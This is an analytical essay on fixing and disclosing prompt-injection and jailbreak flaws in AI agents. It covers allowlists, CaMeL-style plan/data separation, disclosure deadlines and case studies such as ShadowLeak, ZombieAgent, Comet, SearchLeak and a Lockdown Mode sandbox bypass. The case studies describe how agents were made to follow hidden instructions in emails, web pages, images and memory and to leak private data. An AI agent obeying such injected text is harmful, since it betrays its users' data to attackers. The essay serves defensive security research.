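In Rahman and Kim's experiments, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, resisted ten kinds of openly worded attack every time. When the attacks presented the same leak as a routine technical step, the strongest wordings succeeded every time. A published training method designed to resist injection still let 32.5% of attacks through. These tests used simple agents and dated models, and the ChatGPT product itself resisted all 48 valid attempts, for reasons the researchers could not determine. Newer models may well do better, but a low success rate on known wordings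 is weak evidence of how a model will handle the next wording an attacker tries.

Code can act at step 3 by refusing to load any address that is not on an approved list. Rahman and Kim report no leaks with this defence, a result that could have been predicted without an experiment. If the attacker can't read any address on the list, the defence prevents leaks however persuasive the web page is and however the agent disguises the data.

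An approved list is harder to manage on the open web. OpenAI points out that a trusted site may redirect visitors to an untrusted one, and people want to visit far more sites than a short list can hold. So ChatGPT checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations. If the crawler has already seen an address, that address is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets, and the agent may load it automatically. Otherwise, the agent has to look elsewhere or the user sees a warning.

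This control still has gaps. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger notes that an agent can leak small amounts of information through which approved addresses it chooses to load. OpenAI's paper also acknowledges this. Rehberger worries that some of the company's developers may not know about the control and may therefore omit it from new features. The control covers only the web address, so the attacker's text can still distort the summary or make the agent misuse another tool.

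The control makes the product less useful. Many harmless addresses are new or contain personal details for a good reason, such as a car search link that includes the user's city. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT asks users to approve certain links, including every link to a site that has opted out of being catalogued by OpenAI. Frequent warnings also train people to click through them. When the code shows a warning instead of blocking the link, the protection is no longer fully deterministic, because it depends on whether the user reads and understands the warning.

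### Separating the plan from the data

Guarding each sink separately is slow in a product with dozens of tools. In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a more general defence, CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL as using two language models. The planner receives only the user's request and writes the steps of the task as a short program. The quarantined model reads web pages, emails and other untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs, but it cannot give instructions to the planner. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with its origin and permitted readers. Before each call, it checks the labels against a written policy and allows or denies the call.

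In the example above, the planner would write a program that loads the page, has the quarantined model summarise it and shows the summary to the user. The attacker's text reaches only the quarantined model, so it can make the summary false but can't add a step that loads another address. If the user had instead asked the assistant to follow a link on the page and fill in a form there, the program would contain a step that sends data to an address from an untrusted source. The labels would let a policy stop that step from sending private emails.

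Because the separation is in code, researchers can prove properties of it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models agents of this kind mathematically and proves that changes to data labelled untrusted cannot influence any value that counts as trusted. A real product has that guarantee only if its code matches the model and its labels are correct.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure than several rival defences on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and injection attacks, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. The rivals include spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Rahman and Kim tested a simpler split between a planner and a reader. They found no leaks, and the agent kept 90% of its usefulness.

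Some tasks don't fit the design, though. If a user tells an assistant to do whatever an email asks, the steps are in the untrusted text, so a planner that can't read the email can't plan them. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking have a similar problem, since they normally decide on each step after seeing the result of the last one.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) got around this by having the planner write a large program in advance, with a branch for each situation the agent might meet. On a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, the resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction, which is a large loss for a commercial product.

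Foerster and colleagues also explain that the separation determines which actions can happen and in what order, but an attacker can still corrupt the values those actions use. For example, a fake button on a web page can make the agent follow a branch that the planner wrote for a real button. A policy can often detect this when a tool has a clear meaning, such as "send this email to this person". It has little information to use when the action is a click at a certain point on the screen, because the same click might close a window or delete a file.

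### When this view would close a report

A vendor that took this view would first write down the harm the report demonstrated, such as "a web page can make the assistant send private data to a stranger". If the cause was a mistake in ordinary code, the vendor would repair it and search for variants, as Stone recommends. If the cause was the model's tendency to follow injected text, the vendor would have to name a control that prevents the harm even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

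David C's advice suggests a way to test such a control. He says an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. So the vendor's engineers can leave the model out of the test. They write the output an attacker would most want from the model, pass it to the rest of the application, and see whether the harm follows. The result is the same every time, so the test avoids arguments over whether a 1% success rate is low enough. The engineers would repeat the test wherever the product runs and, like P2Patch, would not count an inconclusive result as a pass.

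Perplexity's first patch for Comet would have failed this test, because an altered file address still got through. Its second patch would pass for the route that Zenity had reported. ChatGPT's address check prevents the assistant from silently loading a newly made-up address full of private data, but it does not prevent the small leaks that Rehberger describes. OpenAI could reasonably close a report about the made-up addresses and keep one about the small leaks open.

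Jailbreaks are the hardest case for this view because the harm is usually the answer itself, so there may be no later action for ordinary code to block. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 would count only as a mitigation, as would nearly any other defence that left the model able to give the answer. Most jailbreak reports would therefore stay open indefinitely, so this test suits prompt injection much better.

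Even for prompt injection, removing the effect can take a long time. Rehberger reported the leak through web addresses to OpenAI in early 2023. Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same flaw, generally blocked the loading of images that May. OpenAI took a less drastic approach. It added its first control in December 2023 and strengthened it around August 2025, after Rehberger had found ways past it. A researcher who had promised OpenAI to stay silent until the harmful effect was gone would have waited more than two years.

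## The view that the calendar should decide publication

A researcher can avoid such a long wait by setting the publication date in advance and keeping to it, whether or not anyone agrees that the flaw is fixed. People who favour this approach still want vendors to fix flaws, but they don't want publication to depend on an agreement that the vendor and the researcher may never reach.

### Project Zero's year of fixed dates

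Until the end of 2019, Project Zero published a flaw after 90 days or once the vendor had fixed it, whichever came first, and its researchers decided for themselves when a flaw counted as fixed. Some vendors found these decisions unpredictable, especially when dealing with several of the team's researchers at once. Tim Willis of Project Zero wrote that these vendors saw the unpredictability as a barrier to working with the team on larger problems. For flaws reported from 1 January 2020, Project Zero therefore published the full details on day 90, whether the fix came on day 20 or day 90, unless both sides agreed on an earlier date.

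Willis had other reasons. Project Zero had too often seen vendors "papering over the cracks" instead of fixing the root cause and looking for variants, and he worried that the team's emphasis on speed was making this worse. Under the new rule, a vendor could ship a quick patch and use the rest of the 90 days to improve it. An early patch would also give users longer to install it before Project Zero published the details, so vendors had a reason to hurry.

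The fix date affected publication only if a vendor fixed a flaw during a grace period, in which case Project Zero published on the day of the fix.

Project Zero dropped the rule after a year. Willis (2021) reported that patches had not come significantly sooner, and that vendors still worried about publication before most users had installed them. The team therefore moved to its current 90+30 policy, which explicitly sets aside time for installation, so the publication date again depends on the fix. Willis acknowledged that holding back details makes it harder for outside defenders to test a patch and look for variants.

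Users of a hosted AI product have no patch to install, so one of the main reasons for abandoning the fixed date doesn't apply. A researcher may still want time to retest, but if the vendor deploys a fix on day 20, 70 days remain before publication on day 90. The trial is weaker evidence on whether fixed dates lead to better patches, because Willis didn't say how many patches were incomplete before or during it.

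### Rehberger's month of AI bugs

Johann Rehberger brought deadlines to AI products on a large scale in August 2025, when he published a nearly daily series about flaws in AI agents, mostly coding agents, on his blog Embrace the Red. The blog's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) says that vendors had already fixed many of the flaws, but the series would also draw attention to unresponsive vendors to encourage "accountability and timely action".

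When a vendor had not fixed a flaw, Rehberger usually published after roughly 90 or 120 days and noted the flaw's status. For example, he reported several flaws in Devin, a hosted coding agent, to its maker Cognition on 6 April. Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* says Cognition acknowledged the report within days but never answered his later questions about a fix. He published in early August, after more than 120 days.

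Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace the Red, reported a flaw in OpenHands, All Hands AI's coding agent, on 13 March. The company took 17 days to acknowledge the report and did not reply when he wrote again in June, after 90 days had passed. In July he told the company that he would publish in August, and he did so on the 10th. *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* says that publication lets users "take steps to protect themselves and make informed risk decisions", a phrase he repeated in several posts.

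Unlike Project Zero's 2020 rule, his deadline set only the latest date for publication, and he could publish sooner if the vendor fixed the flaw or refused to. OpenAI closed one report about its hosted coding agent Codex as "Not Applicable" on the day he sent it, 10 June, and he published less than two months later. In late 2025 he also wrote about five flaws in Antigravity, a Google coding tool, about a week after its launch. According to Embrace the Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Google had based the tool on another product, Windsurf, and he had already made these kinds of weakness public. He left out the payloads and held back other flaws until Google fixed them, declined to fix them or missed the deadline.

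Rehberger gave no total for the flaws vendors had fixed. Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, only some of which have "Fixed" in the title. In *The Summer of Johann*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reviewed the first half of the series and found that vendors had left an "alarming number" of flaws unfixed after 90 or 120 days. He thought that fixing most of them would have made the tools much less useful.

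Some vendors fixed flaws quickly. In *Agentic ProbLLMs*, a conference talk in December, Rehberger (2025) listed a flaw in Claude Code that Anthropic fixed in 11 days and one in Amazon Q Developer that Amazon fixed in 12. Both tools run on the user's own machine. Several of the uncertain cases involved hosted products, where he could see much less.

Embrace the Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* concerns ways around ChatGPT's control on web addresses, which is meant to stop an injected instruction from leaking private data. The researcher reported these bypasses to OpenAI in October 2024. Before publishing, he noticed that part of the control was no longer visible from the user's side. He took this as a sign of "relevant changes", but OpenAI did not answer his repeated questions about a fix. The post therefore reports both the change he saw and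 the lack of an answer, and leaves out the payload until the flaw is, "hopefully, fixed". By December he was listing the bypass as fixed.

He was similarly careful about Manus, a general-purpose agent. He had exchanged messages with its makers since 1 June, yet Embrace the Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* says that the status of any fixes "remains unclear". He writes in Embrace the Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* that Google had not mitigated the weakness in its coding agent Jules "as far as I can tell". Such notes are more useful than "fixed" or "unfixed" alone, because readers can tell what the researcher observed and what he had to guess.

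### What a fixed date settles

A vendor and a researcher can easily agree on whether 90 days have passed, even if they could argue for months about whether an attack that works 1% of the time is fixed. A deadline matters most when the vendor stops replying. If Rehberger had promised to stay silent until OpenAI confirmed a fix for ChatGPT, the company could have kept him quiet by not answering.

However, the date is beyond dispute only if both sides know it in advance, and researchers have varied in how long they wait. Rehberger waited 150 days before publishing on OpenHands but only 81 for Jules, although he had reported the underlying weakness in Google's Gemini models in February 2024. HiddenLayer (2025), a security firm, published a flaw in Windsurf after 77 days without a reply. Another firm, Mindgard, reported a flaw in the coding tool Cursor on 15 December 2025 and published it on 14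 July 2026 (*Cursor IDE Binary Planting Code Execution*, 2026). Even Project Zero, which prides itself on consistency, has extended its deadlines in 10 of 2,103 cases. It kept Meltdown and Spectre private for 216 days.

A set date also gives the vendor one less reason to declare a superficial fix, since a narrow patch late in the 90 days no longer delays publication. The researcher can describe any remaining gap in the post.

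But for a hosted product, a fixed date may also remove a reason to hurry. Willis expected vendors to patch early so that users had time to install the patch. A hosted vendor can deploy its fix on day 89 and still protect everyone before publication, but until then its users remain exposed to any attacker who has found the same flaw. The researcher can counter this a little by publishing the full timeline, which shows how long the vendor took.

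### Warning the users

The argument for publishing an unfixed flaw depends heavily on what users can do with the warning. Users of a hosted product can at least choose what to give it. Rehberger advised Devin users to keep sensitive data away from it and not to connect it to a corporate network without understanding the risks. Embrace the Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* recommends that Codex users write their own list of permitted websites, because OpenAI's ready-made list included a domain where an attacker could set up a server. OpenAI had closed the report, so users had no reason to expect that waiting would bring a fix.

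Sometimes the only good precaution is to stop using the product. Synopsys, a software company, found a prompt injection flaw in EmailGPT, an email-writing service, and got no response from the developers within 90 days. Synopsys' *CyRC Vulnerability Advisory* recommends removing the application immediately.

Other precautions work only partly. Embrace the Red's *Cline*, about the coding agent Cline, suggests that users make the agent ask for approval before it reads a file. This limits what an attacker can collect but doesn't protect secrets already in the conversation. For the ChatGPT leak, Rehberger recommended only changes for OpenAI to make.

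A warning about a jailbreak is much less useful, because the people whom the model's answer might harm may never have used the product. Publishing a working jailbreak on day 90 may put pressure on the vendor, but it gives those people little they can act on.

### Attacks that readers can copy

Publishing on a set date sometimes means publishing an attack that still works. Project Zero argues that releasing a small number of unfixed flaws makes no meaningful difference to attackers in the short term. Its reports typically cover only one part of a longer attack, and making that part usable takes substantial work. An attacker skilled enough to do it could usually find another flaw anyway. Patches also tend to arrive soon after a missed deadline, and attackers who use a public flaw are more likely to be detected.

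Project Zero concedes, however, that attackers who reuse public flaws prefer those that need little further work, such as design flaws and logic bugs. Prompt injection fits this description closely, because the payload is often ordinary language and can be most of the attack. Rehberger tested OpenHands with the same text he had used against an Anthropic agent in October 2024, changing only the program the agent was told to download. Anyone who had read his earlier post could have done much the same to another company's product.

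The rest of the reply doesn't apply well to AI products either. Since grace periods began, only about 3% of the flaws Project Zero found were still unpatched when it published them, whereas Willison found many unfixed flaws in half a month of Rehberger's posts. Users also can't count on a patch soon after the deadline. In December 2025, 22 months after Rehberger first reported the problem, Google had still not stopped Gemini models from following instructions in hidden text.

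Rehberger tried to reduce the risk by withholding or redacting the payloads for ChatGPT, Manus and Cline. This probably helps against the least skilled attackers. But the posts still explain which tools the agent has and where the data can leak, and someone who understands this may be able to write the missing text. Rehberger also promised to release the ChatGPT payload once OpenAI had fixed the flaw, so he still had to decide when it was fixed, which publishing on a set date was meant to avoid.

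An approaching publication date can make a hosted vendor move quickly, as it seems to have done with Opera's same-day fix. But if the fix had taken two days longer, a researcher who never made exceptions might have exposed Opera's users by publishing on schedule.

Some people would not wait 90 days at all. mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* argues that prompt injection can't be fixed, and that calling a blocked prompt "fixed" gives defenders a false sense of security. The post compares injected prompts to malware, which defenders share publicly as soon as possible instead of reporting each new sample privately to Microsoft or Apple. It still supports private disclosure of mistakes in an agent's architecture, because a vendor can repair those.

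That distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because the same report often contains both an injected prompt and a repairable mistake. Zenity's calendar invitation was an injected prompt, but it also revealed that Comet's agent could read files it didn't need. If Zenity had published the invitation at once, attackers could have copied it before Perplexity restricted the agent's access. A researcher could publish the prompt alone only if it revealed no repairable mistake, and an outsider may not be able to tell whether it does.

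### Fixed dates and vendor consent

Confidentiality terms that require the vendor's consent to publish also separate publication from whether the flaw is fixed, but they leave the vendor in control of the date. Under the terms of Anthropic's weapons-related bounty, for example, researchers don't gain the right to publish by proving that a fix works or that it has failed.

Leaving vendors to publicize flaws has a poor record, as Google's researchers found before they adopted deadlines. More recently, The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reported that the three companies had paid researchers for flaws in AI agents and then kept quiet about them, so the bounties did nothing to warn users.

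Many researchers negotiate the publication date instead. The security firm Tenable (2025) recorded that Google had finished coding a fix by 11 August 2025 and was waiting to release it. A month later, Google asked Tenable to publish on 1 October, and Tenable agreed. The seven-week delay may be reasonable if the release was difficult, but with a fixed publication date Google would have had to request an exception, which consent terms do not require.

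Consent terms are easiest to defend for jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon, since few of the people warned by publication could take precautions. They are much harder to defend for a flaw in a coding agent, whose users could keep their passwords away from it if they knew. Even when the technique has to stay secret, a researcher could publish the date of the report and the vendor's response. Project Zero has tried something similar since 2025. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it publicly announces the report and its deadline but keeps the technical details private.

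## Whether blocking the reported attack stops altered versions

A vendor that closes a report once the reported attack fails assumes that altered versions will also fail, or at least that working ones will be hard to find. Critics of narrow fixes expect attackers to find a working version quickly. Some evidence comes from researchers who retested a hosted product after its vendor changed it, and some from experiments in which people attacked known defences.

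A later attack is evidence against a fix only if it exploits the same weakness, whether with new wording or by a new route. If it causes the same harm through an unrelated flaw, the earlier fix may still have been sound. Headlines often call both kinds of attack a "bypass".

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

The security firm Radware reported two closely related attacks on ChatGPT in 2025. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Users can connect Deep Research to their Gmail accounts. Radware's researchers sent an email containing hidden instructions for Deep Research to find an employee's name and home address in the inbox, put them in a URL on the attacker's server, and open that URL. OpenAI's servers opened it, so neither the user nor an employer's security software could see the leak.

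The agent refused the first, blunter versions of the email. Sometimes it opened the address but left out the personal details. After several rounds of rewriting, the researchers had a version that worked every time they tested it.

Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties for vendors, and sent a more reliable version the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware and marked the report as resolved on 3 September. Radware (2025) announced the attack on 18 September.

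According to the January 2026 Ars Technica article *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, OpenAI's fix allowed ChatGPT to open web addresses only exactly as it had received them, even when told to add something. This restriction was much broader than a filter for the reported email. Radware thought many variations of its email would have worked before the fix. The restriction probably stopped most of them, because they all relied on the agent adding private data to an address.

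On 26 September, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, Radware reported a way around the restriction. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes the new attack, in which the attacker's email listed complete addresses, each standing for one character. The agent spelled out the private data by opening the matching addresses in order, so it never had to alter an address.

OpenAI had stopped the agent from writing addresses, but the agent could still leak information by choosing which address to open. Picking one of *n* addresses conveys log₂ *n* bits, or about 5.2 bits for a list with one address for each of 26 letters, ten digits and a space. The restriction slowed the leak, so that a 20-character name took about 20 requests instead of one. To close the channel completely, a vendor would have to prevent the attacker from learning which addresses the agent opens, or prevent private data from affecting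 the agent's choice.

ZombieAgent also got around a second safeguard. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory, which stores facts about the user between chats, in any chat where it had already used a connected account such as Gmail. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use the memory first and the account second. A malicious file could plant an instruction in the memory, and in later chats ChatGPT would read it and then fetch the attacker's email from the mailbox. This meant the attack could run every time the user wrote a message, instead of once per email.

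Bugcrowd received the further details it had asked for on 27 September. Two days later, Radware sent an improved version of the attack with a 100% success rate. Bugcrowd confirmed on 30 September that it could reproduce the attack and passed the report to OpenAI. It contacted OpenAI again on 28 October, after Radware asked for an update. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report, and Radware (2026) made it public on 8 January.

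The second fix limits which addresses the agent may open. According to Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, ChatGPT no longer opens links from emails unless they appear in a well-known public index. An attacker can no longer easily use a newly made list of addresses. But Rehberger pointed out, about ChatGPT's address check, that an agent can leak a little information through its choice among approved addresses. ZombieAgent used the same channel, so OpenAI seems to have narrowed it a second time rather than closed it.

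In both ZombieAgent and the earlier attack, the agent obeyed text in a stranger's email and contacted a server the stranger chose. The first fix was incomplete in the usual sense, because it stopped the reported attack but left the same weakness exploitable. Supporters of narrow fixes could count two reports and two successful repairs, but that would be fairer if ZombieAgent had relied on a new mistake.

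### Brave's retests of Comet

Brave found a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser in July 2025, three months before Zenity's report on Comet. Brave makes a competing browser and was developing its own AI agent for it. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib explain that Comet gave its model part of a web page without separating the page's text from the user's request. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of a Reddit discussion in which one comment contained hidden instructions. The agent looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time login code for the user's Perplexity account, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code on Reddit, where the attacker could use them to take over the account.

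They reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity acknowledged it on 27 July and made a first fix. A retest on 28 July found the fix incomplete, and they sent Perplexity more details. On 13 August, after what they called final testing, they concluded that the vulnerability "appears to be patched", and they published on 20 August. They later added a note to the post saying that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack, and that they had reported it again.

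Brave judged the flaw unfixed, then apparently fixed, then unfixed again. It doesn't say what Perplexity changed or whether the last test used the original instructions or altered ones, though its phrase "the kind of attack described here" suggests altered ones. Brave's July retest caught one inadequate fix, but its August test missed whatever it found later. Readers learned of the failure only because Brave kept testing after publication, when researchers have much less reason to continue.

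In October Brave published another attack on Comet. PPC Land reports that the researchers hid instructions in an image as text so faint that people could hardly see it. Comet's text recognition extracted the words and passed them to the model without distinguishing them from the user's request, the same weakness as in July. Because the instructions were in an image, a filter that checked only the ordinary text of a page would have missed them.

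### Three leaks from Microsoft's Copilot

The EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak attacks made Microsoft's Copilot assistants send private data to an attacker. The three overlap only in part, although they look like one flaw that Microsoft kept failing to fix.

Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak in June 2025. The attacker's instructions arrived in an email to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version of Copilot, which can search a company's messages and files. Radware classifies EchoLeak as a client-side leak, meaning the data left when the user's screen displayed something the attacker controlled, such as an image.

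The Reprompt attack affected the consumer version. According to *Reprompt*, by the data security firm Varonis, the victim only had to click once on a genuine Microsoft link. Windows Central (2026) reports that Varonis told Microsoft about the attack in August 2025 and that Microsoft had patched it by 13 January 2026.

SearchLeak brought the one-click attack to the business version. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) divides it into three weaknesses:

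1. Copilot's search page accepted text from the link itself and followed it as an instruction.
2. Microsoft made dangerous formatting in Copilot's answers harmless only once an answer was complete. While the answer was still appearing, the browser could already load an image whose address contained private data.
3. Microsoft's rules let the page load images only from approved domains, but Bing was one of them, and Bing would fetch a further address on request. That further address could belong to the attacker.

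Reprompt and SearchLeak share a cause: both used the first weakness. Varonis had already seen the technique work in the consumer product and was surprised that it also worked in the business product, which was supposed to have stronger protections. Microsoft's repair of Reprompt was probably not comprehensive in Stone's sense, although Varonis doesn't say whether it first tried the technique on the business product before or after that repair.

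EchoLeak and SearchLeak began differently, but both got data out by having the browser load an image, with a trusted Microsoft domain passing the request along. EchoLeak has much less in common with Reprompt, apart from the result and the general tendency of language models to follow instructions in text they should treat only as data.

ChatGPT, like Microsoft's product, has had an exit through a trusted domain. Tenable (2025) got past an earlier ChatGPT link filter using Bing links that redirect visitors to other sites, because the filter treated Bing as a trusted domain. A vendor that blocked only the reported link would leave every other redirecting service on its approved list available. Varonis advises security teams to check their approved lists for any domain that fetches addresses on a user's behalf, which is the kind of search for variants that Stone recommends.

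Varonis says that SearchLeak needed all three weaknesses to work, so Microsoft could have stopped it by repairing any one of them. The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned the whole chain a single vulnerability number on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical. Outsiders can't tell from that number whether Microsoft repaired one weakness or all three, and any that remain could be used in another attack.

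### The bypass of Lockdown Mode

OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, to prevent leaks however an attacker words the instructions. It limits or turns off features that connect ChatGPT to the web or other services. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced the setting for enterprise customers in February 2026, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June.

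Willison (2026) approved of the design because its mechanisms are deterministic and don't rely on an AI system to evaluate each request, since a clever enough attack might subvert such a system. OpenAI was more cautious, warning that data might still leak through "unforeseen combinations of capabilities, or newly discovered techniques", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

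The security firm Check Point found such a combination. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) traces it to a feature that displays web pages inside ChatGPT. The displayed page runs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to isolate it from the rest of the application and from outside servers. *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) explains that OpenAI had replaced the browser function that opens popups with one that first asks the user. But the sandbox's settings still permitted popups, and a page could get an unmodified copy of the function. A popup opened with that copy ran outside the sandbox and outside Lockdown Mode's limits. In one of the desktop apps, a malicious custom version of ChatGPT could send the user's whole chat history to an attacker without the user clicking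 anything.

OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September that it had removed the permission for popups from the sandbox. Check Point retested, found that the technique no longer worked, and published on 5 November.

This example from ordinary code shows the difference between blocking an attack and removing what it needs. Replacing the function stopped the expected way of opening a popup, but removing the permission should stop every way of opening one from the preview, unless the browser itself has a flaw.

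Even a good repair of this kind blocks only one way to get data out of the product. A week before Check Point published, the security firm Parameter Labs described a different flaw in the same preview feature that let a shared ChatGPT link take over a user's account. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two were separate vulnerabilities. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had described another way to get conversations out of ChatGPT, through the environment where it runs code. It would be unfair to treat any of these flaws as evidence that the fix for another had failed, but the distinction may not matter much to a customer who turned on Lockdown Mode to keep data in.

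### A fix that appears to have held

Mozilla's Tabstack, a hosted service that AI agents use to browse the web, is a more encouraging case. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes how Brave researchers asked Tabstack to summarise a web page containing invisible instructions. Tabstack instead went to another site and submitted a form filled in with the conversation so far. Brave reported the flaw on 13 May 2026, and Mozilla confirmed it the next day. On 1 June Mozilla said it had a fix, which Brave verified independently.

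Brave gives no sign in its post that the fix later failed, but it also doesn't say what Mozilla changed or how many altered versions it tried. Brave had also been fairly positive about Comet until it tested again. In the same post, Brave argues that nobody can fully solve prompt injection with current language models, so it evidently did not take its successful retest to mean that Tabstack was immune.

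### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined how 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection hold up when an attacker studies them and keeps trying. Most had reported attack success rates close to zero, but their developers had mostly tested them against fixed collections of known attacks or automated attacks not tailored to the defence. A vendor makes much the same mistake if it retests only the payload in a report, meaning the exact input the researcher used.

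The researchers, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked the defences with a program that generates a batch of inputs, scores how close each comes to working, and uses the promising ones to write the next batch. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

| How the defence works | Defences tested | Result of the adaptive attacks |
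| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% success for all three |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100% against Circuit Breakers, every case tested against StruQ, 96% against MetaSecAlign |
| Places a separate detector around the model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
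| Relies on a test hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% against MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

The same defences had done very well against known attacks. Only 2% of the standard attacks in one benchmark had worked against MetaSecAlign, and as few as 1% had worked against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. A low success rate for old attacks therefore predicted almost nothing about how often new ones would succeed.

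The results for detectors matter most here, because a detector is often the quickest fix for a vendor to deploy. Many of the successful injections looked like routine notes about company procedure, so a detector could not have caught them without also flagging a lot of harmless text. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem either. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having, since they stop unsophisticated attackers with few resources.

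These percentages probably don't apply directly to vendors' fixes. The attackers had ample computing power, because the aim was to find out whether each defence could fail rather than how much work it took. In the attacks on detectors, the program had access to the detector's confidence score, which a hosted product would normally hide. A vendor can also watch for someone making thousands of attempts and close the account.

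But hiding information from attackers may help less than vendors would like. People in the competition had only limited information about the defences, yet they collectively succeeded on every task in a selected set, compared with 69% for the automated search. The group's result is the more relevant comparison for a product with millions of users, though it doesn't mean that each participant could break each defence.

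None of the 12 defences was a deterministic control on what an agent can do, so the study doesn't weaken the case for such controls. Evidence from 2026 suggests that newer safeguards have the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute jailbroke GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, both current products with layered defences, and each jailbreak took hours. Rahman and Kim also found that reworded web pages defeated a model that had resisted openly worded ones, although their experiments used older models.

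### Training a filter on a few examples

The best evidence for the opposite conclusion comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which assumes that some jailbreaks will always get through and studies how much a vendor can learn from the first few it sees. When a new jailbreak appears, a language model writes many others like it, and the vendor uses these to train a filter that should recognise the whole family instead of one prompt.

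The most effective of the five methods compared was further training of a classifier that checks the user's input. With only one example of each jailbreak strategy, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of less familiar variants by a factor of more than 15. If a jailbreak had originally worked 60% of the time, its success rate would fall below 0.25% for the same kind and below 4% for less familiar variants.

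Both reductions are large, so a filter trained on a reported attack can also give some protection against other attacks. That protection weakens as attacks differ more from the reported one. On these figures, roughly 16 times as many unfamiliar variants would get through as familiar ones. The models are now old, so the exact factors are mainly of historical interest.

Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its new Fable 5 classifier corresponds to the first of these two measurements. The second would be more useful for deciding whether to count the report as closed.

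Rapid response and *The Attacker Moves Second* seem to contradict each other because each let only one side adapt. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker improve against a fixed defence. Peng and colleagues improved the defence, then tested it on attacks that nobody had designed to beat the new filter. In practice both sides adapt, so the outcome depends a good deal on who is faster.

In the cases with reliable dates, researchers found problems with the fixes faster than vendors responded. Brave took a day to find that Perplexity's first fix was incomplete, and more than two weeks passed before a later version appeared to work. Zenity took four days to get past a different Perplexity patch, and the replacement took another 15. Radware got around OpenAI's August fix in less than two months, including the time before it had confirmation that a fix existed. OpenAI then took 81 days to respond.

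Rapid response also requires the vendor to notice the attack. A vendor can realistically notice jailbreaks, because the attacker has to send every attempt through the vendor's service and often has to make many. A prompt injection may need to succeed only once, against one person, through an ordinary-looking email. By the time the vendor has an example to train on, the attacker may already have that person's data. The case for treating a well-trained filter as a fix is therefore considerably stronger for jailbreaks than for prompt injection, which makes a single rule for both harder to justify.

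### Why the cases give no failure rate

The published cases, including ShadowLeak and Comet, can't show that most fixes for hosted AI products fail, because a bypassed fix is much more newsworthy than one that held. Radware could write a second post about ChatGPT because its second attack worked. Had it failed, Radware would probably have had nothing to publish beyond a line in a timeline.

This effect can be strong. Suppose altered attacks get past 10% of all fixes, and researchers publish every bypass but only one in 20 of the fixes that hold. Out of 100 fixes, the public would hear of 10 failures and about five successes, a failure rate of nearly 70%. If the true rate were 50%, the public would see 95%. The public record would look bad in both cases, even though the true failure rate is five times higher in the second.

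Radware, Varonis and Check Point sell security products, and Brave competes with Comet. These commercial interests also affect the record, because they influence which products the companies test and which results they advertise. They are no reason to doubt the attacks themselves, which the affected vendors mostly confirmed and repaired.

Other biases hide failures. Researchers don't retest every fix, and those they don't retest stay on record as successes. Some researchers who find a bypass can't publish it without the vendor's consent, and criminals who find one have reason to keep it secret. The true failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than it appears from these cases, though it seems more likely to be lower because few successful fixes are publicized.

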